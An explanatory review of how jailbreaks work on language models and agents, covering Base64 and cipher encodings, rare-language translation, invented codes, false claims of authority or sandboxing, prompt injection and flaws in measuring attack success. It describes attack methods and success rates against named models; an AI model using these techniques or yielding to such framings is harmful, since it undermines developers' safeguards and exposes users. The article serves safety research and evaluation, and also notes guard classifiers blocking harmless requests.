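# Encoded requests and false claims of authority: why some jailbreaks work on language-model agents

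## Deployed agents, safety training and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Many jailbreaks change only how a harmful request is presented. Some use an encoding such as Base64, a standard way of representing data as printable characters. In others, the speaker gives false context by claiming to be a developer or administrator, saying that the model is running in a test environment, or presenting the harmful step as required procedure. Researchers have studied such inputs since 2023, at first mostly in chatbots that could only produce text. Companies now also run language models as agents connected to tools, files or accounts, so a model's output can cause actions.

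### Pretraining and safety training

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a likely next one. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of text, which gives a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then fine-tune the base model on data formatted as a series of messages, which gives a chat model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, points out that a chat model still only continues a sequence. The software around it marks where the user's message ends and the reply starts. Without the marker that opens the reply, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

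In safety training, which follows pretraining, developers use human preferences between answers or feedback from another AI system to adjust the model until it refuses certain categories of request. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to such a request by submitting a modified version of it. A garbled request can produce an answer to a different question, so Wei and colleagues labelled each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic response or "unclear", which covers cases like a recipe for a bath bomb in reply to a question about a bomb. They did not grade the answers for accuracy.

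A language model generates a refusal one token at a time, as it does any other reply. It has no separate list of forbidden acts, so whether it refuses a request unlike the examples in its safety training depends on how well that training generalises.

### What an agent's context contains

An agent needs host software to assemble the model's input, run the model and carry out the tool calls the model writes. The input, or context, usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's instructions. Tool descriptions come next, followed by the user's messages, notes saved from earlier sessions (the agent's memory), the model's earlier output, and anything the tools have returned, such as a web page, a file or an email.

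OpenAI gives an example in its documentation for harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models. A system message states the date. A developer message tells the model to answer in riddles and describes two functions, one to look up the user's location and one to look up the weather. A user message asks about the weather in San Francisco. The software joins these messages into one string, puts a marker with the role's name in front of each part, and ends the string with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the model then writes a call to the weather function, the host runs the function, appends the result and runs the model again on the longer string.

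The model receives all its input in a single stream. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes role markers as showing how much authority each part of that stream has, with system prompts outranking user messages and tool output meant to be treated as information rather than instructions. Developers train models to follow such a ranking of instructions by source, called an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this hierarchy as levels of authority.

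### Role labels, role claims and authentication

Suppose a library deploys an agent that can renew loans and cancel late fees. A borrower types that she is the head librarian and wants her fee cancelled. The host labels her message as user input because it came through the chat window, and she cannot change that label if the host is properly built. Anybody could type the same claim about their role. Authentication happens outside the model, where the library's login system uses a password or a key to check whether her account really belongs to the head librarian. Authorisation then determines what that account may do.

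The effect of her claim depends on where the library checks permissions. If the fee tool looks up the account's permissions before it runs, her claim cannot cancel any fees, whatever text the model produces. If the tool accepts every call from the agent, the library's only safeguard is how the model responds to that one sentence. An unverified claim that the speaker or the agent itself has a more privileged role than it really does is called role elevation.

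In principle, the model should go by the host's label and treat the claim as user text. Ye and colleagues tested whether models' internal representations of roles follow the labels. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in different role tags, so that the probes could pick up only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probes gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags, so the style of the passages outweighed the label. These figures come from one conversation, though the researchers found the same pattern in other models.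 They also report that simply stating where a text comes from can shift the perceived role.

For security engineers, the lesson is to put the decisive check outside the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can send a database its commands and its data separately, so that the database engine never executes the data. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation, so training it to rank its instructions makes an attack harder but doesn't create a boundary. David C recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model, and repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under that rule, the library's agent could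 do only what the borrower could do while it handled the borrower's message.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and kinds of harm

The borrower speaks to the agent herself, but a third party can also get text into the agent's context without speaking to it. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve the application. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows an instruction planted in material it reads. The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaking. Usage still varies. Ye and colleagues, for instance, also apply the term to a user's message that imitates a system prompt.

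Whether an attack is a jailbreak or a prompt injection affects who gets hurt and which defence applies. In a jailbreak, the user wants something the developer or deployer has ruled out. In a prompt injection, the user is often the victim, because the agent acts on a stranger's instruction with the user's access. The agent is then what security engineers call a "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting on their behalf. Encodings and false claims of authority appear in both kinds of attack, since a person can type them into a chat or plant them in a file.

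Harmful text and harmful actions also need different tests, and Ye and colleagues ran one of each. For text, they used StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests in which a grader judges whether an answer really helps with the request. For actions, they gave an agent command-line access and a local file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page containing a planted command. They counted the attack as successful if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Ordinary planted commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on most of the models, and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b.

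It is easier to tell whether an agent has uploaded a file than whether an essay it wrote is harmful, but the harm in an action depends on facts that the request may not contain. For example, deleting a scratch copy of a folder is routine, but deleting the only copy is a disaster. A sandbox claim, which is a claim that the agent is in an isolated test environment, works by changing what the agent believes about those facts.

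### How Base64 works

An encoded request, such as one written in Base64, doesn't need a false story. Base64 lets people send images and other files through systems, such as email, that were built to carry only plain text characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) gives the internet standard. The encoder takes three eight-bit bytes at a time and splits the 24 bits into four groups of six. Six bits can represent any number from 0 to 63, and a fixed table assigns one printable character to each number.

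Take the text "Hi!". In the usual computer code for characters, "H" is 72, "i" is 105 and "!" is 33, or 01001000, 01101001 and 00100001 in binary. Joined together, these give 010010000110100100100001. The encoder divides the 24 bits as follows:

| Six-bit group | 010010 | 000110 | 100100 | 100001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 18 | 6 | 36 | 33 |
| Character | S | G | k | h |

The result is "SGkh". Three bytes become four characters, so encoded text is about a third longer than the original. When the number of bytes is not a multiple of three, the encoder fills the last group with zeros and adds one or two equals signs. Wei and colleagues, whose experiments made the Base64 jailbreak well known, mistakenly describe the scheme as turning each byte into three characters, which would triple the length.

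Because the six-bit groups don't line up with the letters, a small shift in the text changes the encoding of everything after it. Adding a space before "Hi!" changes its encoding to "IEhpIQ==". A filter that searches for particular English words won't find them in encoded text. But Base64 has no key, and anyone with the table can reverse it. Josefsson warns that it gives no "computational confidentiality", and mentions people who accidentally revealed a password by posting a log in which it was only encoded. A model that can decode Base64 gets the same information from an encoded request as from a plain one.

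### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the harmful output or action. This rate depends on the model, but also on who or what judges the attempts, which requests the researchers chose, and what they counted as one attempt.

A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the responses are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. One attack translated requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases scored this attack at 96.0%, while a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing scored it at 2.7%. The researchers reviewed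 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Tests of encodings are open to the same error, because a model may decode a Base64 string and stop there, without refusing or helping. The language-model judge was not always the strictest. It scored a different attack, based on nested fiction, at 37.3%, while a fine-tuned classifier found no successes.

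Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected result as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its mistakes fall differently. (A TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 give the 60%.) The formula matters most for well-defended models. If α is close to zero, nearly everything the judge reports is its own false positives.

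A high response rate is weak evidence that a model is unsafe if many of the test prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, who had reported that Vicuna-7B answered 52% of them without a jailbreak. Many were innocuous, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one asked for something that clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

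The denominator is the easiest of the three to overlook. Many studies count requests, and score a request as a success if any one of several responses to it was harmful. If each response has an independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that rated one method more effective than a rival because its success rate was 89% rather than 31%, though the 89% was based on the best of 392 responses and the 31% on a single response.

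Repeating a request can be enough to get past a weak refusal. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B fifty harmful requests in their original wording. The language-model judge found no successes when they sampled one response per request, but at least one success for half of the requests when they sampled 100. That is a success rate of 50% per request, but the rate per response could be as low as 0.5%, if each of those 25 requests produced only one harmful response. Other studies use different denominators. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses responses, and also reports the rate of unsafe responses to the unmodified prompts so that readers can see what the attack added. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses whole conversations.

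### Two families of framing

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, including encoding and obfuscation, privilege escalation (claims of an administrator or developer mode) and fictional scenarios, such as passing a request off as a controlled experiment. For agents, these reduce to encoded requests, which change the characters but keep the meaning, and false context, which leaves the request readable but misstates who is asking, where the agent is running or why the step is necessary. Wei and colleagues proposed two failure modes of safety training, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives, to explain why jailbreaks work. For the cases from 2023 to 2026, the question is which models complied with which framing, how often, and why training that produced a refusal of the plain request did or did not carry over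 to the encoded or falsely framed version.

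## Base64 requests to GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

Both explanations come from experiments that Wei and colleagues ran in late April and early May 2023 and published that July. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and its smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The companies have since replaced all three, and later models behave very differently, so the success rates are out of date, but researchers still use the explanations.

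### Thirty ways of presenting a request

The main test used 32 harmful requests. Sixteen came from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4, and the researchers adapted the other sixteen from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records testers' attempts to provoke harmful output. These requests were a hard test for the attacks because the developers had used such examples to guide safety training. The researchers presented each request in 30 ways, including plain English, and took each model's most likely answer. They labelled the answers by hand because many were encoded and full of errors. As a control, they also applied every attack to one harmless question, whose answer is "unicorn".

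The table gives the share of the 32 requests that got a harmful, on-topic answer.

| Presentation | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Plain request, reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 request, reply in any form | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request with no other text | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 request, reply in Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Base64 with a set opening phrase and a ban on words of refusal | 56% | 66% | 0% |
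| The same, with added rules of style | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| The same, with style rules and a website format | 94% | 81% | 3% |

These counts are small. GPT-4's 34% is 11 of 32 requests, so given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 52%. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, but on GPT-4, encoding only the request worked for three requests and encoding only the reply worked for two. On Claude, the counts were none and one. The table supports their other conclusion much better, that encoding both works far better than encoding either alone.

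One of their transcripts suggests a reason. GPT-4 received a Base64 request, was free to reply in English, and wrote out the decoded request before refusing it. This put the harmful request into the model's context in ordinary English, the kind of text that safety training covers. When a model replies entirely in Base64, it does not write out the request in English.

The researchers tried only the three strongest attacks on a second, larger set of requests, so there is no comparable figure for Base64 alone. GPT-4 wrote the requests, and the researchers kept the 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude refused in plain form. To avoid tuning the attacks to these requests, they did not look at them until they had collected the data. The combination in the last row of the table succeeded on 93% of the requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

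### Mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues explain the Base64 results by a mismatch between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers pretrain a model on far more varied text than they use for safety training.
2. From that text, a large model learns to read Base64 and to follow instructions written in it.
3. Safety training contains few or no requests in Base64.
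4. A habit of refusal learned from ordinary language does not reliably extend to text that looks so different.

If all four hold, the model will answer some encoded requests that it would refuse in plain English.

The experiment supports the second premise. GPT-4 answered the unicorn question in Base64, and it could not have given on-topic answers to encoded requests without reading them. The third premise is a reasonable guess. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their safety-training data, and the researchers acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

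The fourth premise needs qualifying, because the models often refused Base64 requests too. Under the standard Base64 attack, GPT-4 refused 66% of the requests and Claude 56%. Safety training may have generalised most of the way to an encoding it had never included, or it may have included some encoded examples, and the results fit either explanation.

### Competing objectives

The second explanation is that developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt for which refusing would go against the other two.

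The simplest case is an attack in which the user asks the model to begin its answer with a particular cheerful sentence. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the sentence. In ordinary text, a refusal hardly ever follows an enthusiastic opening, and the model's training to produce likely text therefore favours answering the request.

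Wei and colleagues tested this by changing the wording of the added instructions. The cheerful opening worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4, while a neutral "Hello!" worked on 6%. Rules that banned common words of refusal worked on 25%, but reversing the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers worked on none. The content of the instructions mattered, since extra text alone would have had the same effect in both versions.

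It is harder to establish from outside whether the pull came from the training objectives, but OpenAI's published objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, offers some support. It combines the reward for good answers with a penalty for drifting from the original model and a term for performance on pretraining text, so the developer was trading one aim against another even during safety training. But Claude v1.3 ignored the cheerful opening on all 32 requests, although Anthropic trained it towards the same broad aims, so competing objectives can explain how a refusal fails but do not predict which models will fail.

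The same explanation covers false context as well as odd instructions. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the example of justifications such as "for research", which increase the weight the model gives to helpfulness relative to safety.

The two failure modes mix in practice. The standard Base64 attack also tells the model what form its reply should take, and Wei and colleagues note that the start of an encoded reply steers the rest much as a set opening phrase does. When they added the opening phrase and the ban on refusal words to Base64, the success rate on Claude rose from 38% to 66%, though the phrase alone had not worked.

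### A model that cannot read the request

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, gave the fewest harmful answers to Base64 requests. Under the standard Base64 attack, 91% of its responses were "unclear" rather than refusals, and it failed the unicorn question too. In one published example, it replied that it could not understand the message, while GPT-4 answered the same message in detail. Wei and colleagues conclude that some vulnerabilities appear only once a model is capable enough.

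This protection covers only what the model can't read. A popular role-play prompt in plain English worked on 97% of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% of those to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks worked on every model.

If a test sends only harmful requests, a model that doesn't understand them can easily look safe. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, point out that the 2023 experiments used only one harmless question as a control. Claude failed that question under the Base64 attack but answered 12 of the 32 harmful requests, so one question was too few. Zhang and colleagues sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, in several encodings. None of the four could read Base64. Mistral-7B also couldn't read the mathematical bold alphabet, so it refused everything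 written in it, harmful or not.

A model that can decode requests may still fail to distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B could decode text in which look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters, but it refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless requests written this way. In plain English, it refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. A benchmark with only harmful requests would have made the model look safer on the encoded text.

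### Safeguards as capable as the model

Wei and colleagues conclude from the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 that a classifier built on a weaker model may not protect a stronger one. If the weaker model cannot decode Base64, the classifier cannot recognise a harmful request or reply written in it. An attacker then needs only to find an ability that the stronger model has and the classifier lacks. Human reviewers have the same difficulty with text they can't read. The researchers therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They add that models can help to find the gaps. When they asked Claude v1.3 to disguise a request in a form it could itself recover, it sometimes chose Base64.

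This argument is stronger for disguises that nobody has listed in advance than for Base64. A few lines of ordinary code, with no language ability, can decode Base64 and pass the result to a simple classifier.

Wei and colleagues also argue that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself. Competing objectives result from what developers train a model to do, so a larger model trained in the same way has the same conflict. Scale may worsen mismatched generalisation, because a more capable model can understand requests in more forms, and safety training does not automatically expand to cover them. Their example was ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along the alphabet. GPT-4's responses to ROT13 requests were unclear 62% of the time, but Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might read the code reliably.

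This argument is about scale alone. It doesn't rule out larger models being safer if their developers extend safety training to the new abilities or use those abilities to improve the training.

### Ciphers

If more capable models are more vulnerable, a stronger model should give more harmful answers than a weaker one in any code it reads better. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested this with a method called CipherChat. They told the model that the conversation would be in a cipher, explained the cipher, and gave three examples of harmful exchanges written in it. They then sent the enciphered request and decoded the answer with a program. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were unsafe.

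GPT-3.5 Turbo could not hold a conversation in the Caesar cipher, which here shifted each letter three places, so that "cat" became "fdw". GPT-4 gave natural, relevant answers in the cipher 94% of the time, and 73.4% of its responses to requests about crime were unsafe. Both models could converse to some degree in ASCII, which represents letters as numerical codes. Across all eleven categories of harm, 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses and 72.1% of GPT-4's were unsafe. In plain English, neither model gave an unsafe answer to the crime requests, and adding the harmful examples raised the rates only to 3.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% for GPT-4.

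These numbers fit the prediction, but they also depended on the harmful examples. On the crime requests, GPT-4's unsafe rate in ASCII fell from 68.3% to 6.5% without those examples, and to 2.0% with harmless ones. The oddest result came from SelfCipher, a version in which Yuan and colleagues told GPT-4 it was using a cipher but left the examples and the request in ordinary English. The unsafe rate was 70.9%, and it dropped to 1.0% when the researchers replaced the words for the cipher with "English". Unfamiliar characters cannot explain this result, because the requests contained none. A false description of the conversation was enough to produce unsafe responses, at least when harmful examples came with it.

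A model could read a cipher and still answer safely. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid responses in ASCII 96% of the time, and none of them were unsafe. Yuan and colleagues also invented random letter substitutions that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. These ciphers did not work at all, even with more than ten examples.

### Languages with little training text

Rare human languages are a more natural test because nobody designed them to conceal anything. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the answers back. Human annotators labelled the answers using the same three categories as in the Base64 experiments.

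GPT-4 gave harmful, on-topic answers to 53% of the requests in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic, compared with less than 1% in English and in Italian. The widely quoted figure of 79% counts a request as a success if it worked in any of four low-resource languages. The rates were lower for Hmong (29%) and Guarani (16%), largely because about two-thirds of the responses were unclear. GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request, so its ability limited this attack too. Yong and colleagues regard the results as mismatched generalisation, but they say they have shown how the attack works and not why, because they had no information on GPT-4's training.

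Their comparison with older attacks gave an early sign of how quickly these rates change. Base64 worked on 0.19% of the requests, or one in 520, down from 34% in the earlier experiments. That was a lower rate than for plain English. They suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against Base64. The earlier experiments used different requests, but that could hardly account for such a large fall. If OpenAI did train GPT-4 against Base64, the training had not carried over to requests in Zulu.

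A jailbreak can prevent a refusal without producing a dangerous answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and found that the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as less likely to refuse. They tested 37 kinds of jailbreak on Dolphin, a model further trained to undo its safety training, so any drop in the quality of its harmful answers had to come from lost ability. They also applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

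*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) also found low-quality answers to attacks that used ciphers and rare languages, but notes that such attacks could become more dangerous as models grow more fluent in those ciphers and languages.

### Codes taught within the conversation

By October 2024, models could learn the kind of invented code that GPT-4 could not learn a year earlier. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) generated random codes, taught each one to the model through translated examples, and then used it to send a harmful request. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, so anyone who knows the code can reverse it.

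The researchers could adjust the code's difficulty. Their main measure, dispersion, is the number of letters the code changes. A code that only turns a into e, e into o and o into a has a dispersion of 3 and writes "code" as "cado". At a dispersion of 26, every letter changes. Codes that replace letters with numbers are even harder.

The next table shows results on 320 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any of the random codes led to a harmful answer. A language model judged the answers, and people then checked them. The last column gives the share of requests that succeeded with at least one of eleven existing encodings and ciphers, including Base64.

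| Model | Random codes | Codes tried per request | Existing encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 36 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 | 28.1% |

Repeated attempts account for much of the difference between the columns. On every model, they more than doubled the success rate of a single random code.

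Huang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack, based on a separate experiment with 35 requests and six attempts each. In that experiment, the attack's peak success rate was highest against the strongest model of a family. The larger test supports this less clearly, since GPT-4o resisted the attack slightly better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini despite facing more attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable of the Claude models, was also the hardest to jailbreak with existing encodings. Greater capability seems to have increased the danger from new codes more than from codes developers already knew.

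The effect of difficulty is clearer. The smaller models refused requests in easy codes and produced gibberish in very hard ones, and the attack worked best in between. Huang and colleagues' explanation, computational overload, differs from mismatched generalisation. They suggest that a model working in a difficult code has to translate, compose an answer and recognise harm at the same time, and so becomes worse at recognising harm. In support, they found that scores on ordinary exam questions fell steadily as the codes got harder. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a similar threshold, beyond which a task is hard enough to defeat safety training but the model still tries to help.

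This evidence does not clearly favour either overload or mismatched generalisation. A harder code demands more work from the model, but it also looks less like anything in safety training, so both explanations predict more harmful answers as codes get harder, until the model can no longer understand the request. To separate them, an experiment would have to vary either the work a code demands or its resemblance to safety training while holding the other fixed.

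Huang and colleagues also directly tested the argument that safeguards should be as capable as the model they protect. They protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers that checked both its input and its output, and allowed six codes per request. Without any guard, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of the requests. Classifiers based on GPT-4o-mini lowered this by 9 percentage points and blocked 12% of harmless requests. Claude 3 Haiku let almost nothing harmful through, but it also blocked 96% of harmless requests. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded itself, it blocked no harmless requests, but the success rate fell by only 10 points and the running cost tripled. The weaker guards' failures are roughly consistent with the argument. However, the equally capable guard avoided false alarms but still let most of the attacks through, so equal capability is at best one of several requirements.

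### Decoding a request in order to refuse it

A model's ability to read a code can also help it refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method for its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI taught these models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about the policies when given a request. In the published example, a user sends o1 a request in ROT13 and tells it not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the encoding as a trick, and refuses.

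Wei and colleagues had expected a later model to master ROT13. They were right, but in this example the model also refused the request. A single selected transcript is weak evidence of how often that happens, though OpenAI also reports that the method generalises well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. Wei and colleagues' claim about scale still stands, because OpenAI had changed the training as well as the model. But the expectation that a fixed code will work better on a stronger model no longer holds. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a confirmed success rate of 0.2% or less for encodings and ciphers of this kind.

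## Encoded requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in 2026

The 0.2% figure comes from Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of automated attacks on Anthropic's models. Franco heads an AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The first version of the study, published in June 2026, covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. The figure pools six kinds of attack, one of which is Base64.

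### Six fixed templates

Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, copyright, cybersecurity and child safety. Franco put each request through six templates, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model: Base64, character ciphers, splitting the request into pieces, placing example exchanges before it, a stock role-play, and the format of a Wikipedia article. The templates are static, meaning they change every request in the same way regardless of how the model replies. Opus 4.8 gave a confirmed harmful answer in 80 attempts (0.17%) and Fable 5 in 17 (0.04%).

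There is no separate success rate for the Base64 template, but the totals give an upper limit. If every confirmed success had come from that template, it would have worked on 80 of the 7,826 requests to Opus 4.8 (1.0%) and on 0.2% of those to Fable 5. The real rates are probably well below these limits.

The size of this fall since 2023 depends on the baseline. Wei and colleagues got high success rates with Base64 requests to Claude only when it also replied in Base64. Franco describes the templates as transformations of the request. If the replies were in ordinary text, a Base64 request with no other technique has gone from rarely working on an Anthropic model to almost never working. Franco did not repeat the combined attacks that were so successful in 2023.

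Franco's test does not fully support the conclusion that "obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack against frontier models". All six templates use well-known techniques, so a developer could have trained against each of them. Franco did not test new codes taught within the conversation, which had worked far better than existing encodings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

The counts also depend on the judges, though less for the templates than for other attacks. A scoring model flagged apparent successes during each attack. Five models from five companies then judged every flagged reply, and Franco counted a reply only if at least four judged it harmful. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the replies it judged, while the other four models confirmed between 58% and 67%, so a reply usually counted only if all four of them judged it harmful.

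Franco's June version used a majority vote of three judges, one of which approved nearly everything. Changing the panel cut the strongest attack's confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 from 901 to 667, but cut the templates' successes only from 85 to 80. Neither panel could recover successes that the scoring model had missed, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

### Rewriting the request instead of encoding it

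Attacks that reworded the request did much better. Franco gave this job to an attacker model, an open-weight model from the Qwen family with its refusals removed, and used it in three ways:

- In tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a request, a scorer rates the target's replies, and the attacker develops the most promising versions for up to three rounds.
- In iterative refinement, it reads the target's last refusal and rewrites the prompt, up to twelve times.
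- In one-shot persuasion, it reframes the request once, for example by appealing to authority or posing a hypothetical, without any feedback from the target.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

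A tree-search attempt can contain many prompts and a template attempt only one, so counting by request makes the comparison fairer. At most 1.0% of the requests to Opus 4.8 succeeded under any of the six templates, against 8.52% under tree search. Persuasion also uses a single prompt per attempt, and worked about 18 times as often as a template on Opus 4.8 and 12 times as often on Fable 5. Long searches added little. On both Fable models, just over half of the successful tree searches succeeded in the first round.

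Franco calls the remaining weakness "contextual, not lexical". On this reading, the models recognise a request despite altered characters but still accept false claims about its context, such as that the work is authorised security testing.

However, the attacks that worked differed from the ciphers in two ways. They changed the context while leaving the request readable, and a model wrote new text for each request. The stock role-play and the Wikipedia format also changed the context and left the request readable, but they failed too. The results could therefore reflect the difference between fixed and tailored attacks as much as the difference between encoding and framing. Franco did not test a tailored encoding, which would have helped to separate the two.

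### Why the newest model did worst

Tree search and persuasion attacks together succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. These rates partly reflect how often each model replied at all. Fable 5 returned some text in 56.1% of these attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Opus 4.8 in 91.0%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so frequent empty replies lower the success rate.

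Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from not replying. This doesn't explain the persuasion results. Among answered attempts, persuasion succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5, 3.1% on Opus 4.8 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. The rate for Fable 5.1 was about fourteen times the rate for Fable 5.

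Anthropic's own tests had similar results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports how models responded to harmful requests without a system prompt or the additional production safeguards. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them and Fable 5 to 96.94%. Because the extra safeguards were off, the decline must have been in the model itself. Anthropic's policy experts also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For instance, it was slightly more willing to voice an extremist persona when the user presented this as an academic exercise.

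Franco and Anthropic also both report that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined a request and then helped with it anyway. Franco read a sample of the successful persuasion attempts and found that about a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal or an educational framing, then provided the substance of what was requested. Anthropic describes replies that refused the explicit request but then gave closely related practical detail, though it graded these replies strictly and many of them discouraged the harmful act.

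Neither Franco nor Anthropic establishes why this happened. Training a model to turn away fewer legitimate users could produce this pattern. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 (0.34% versus 0.59%). The two models were equally safe there on harmful requests, at 99.53% and 99.54%, because the site's system prompt adds safety instructions. Franco's tests did not simulate such system prompts, so the gap may be smaller for users of the site.

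The size of the decline is also uncertain because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacker, Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B. A better attacker would raise the success rate even if the target had not changed. Franco replies that a better attacker should help every attack about equally, and says that the gap under tree search was "exactly zero" once empty replies were excluded. The study's own results show a small gap, with rates of 9.7% and 12.1%. The help may not be equal either, because a more skilful writer might matter most in one-shot persuasion, where the attacker gets no feedback to correct a poor first draft.

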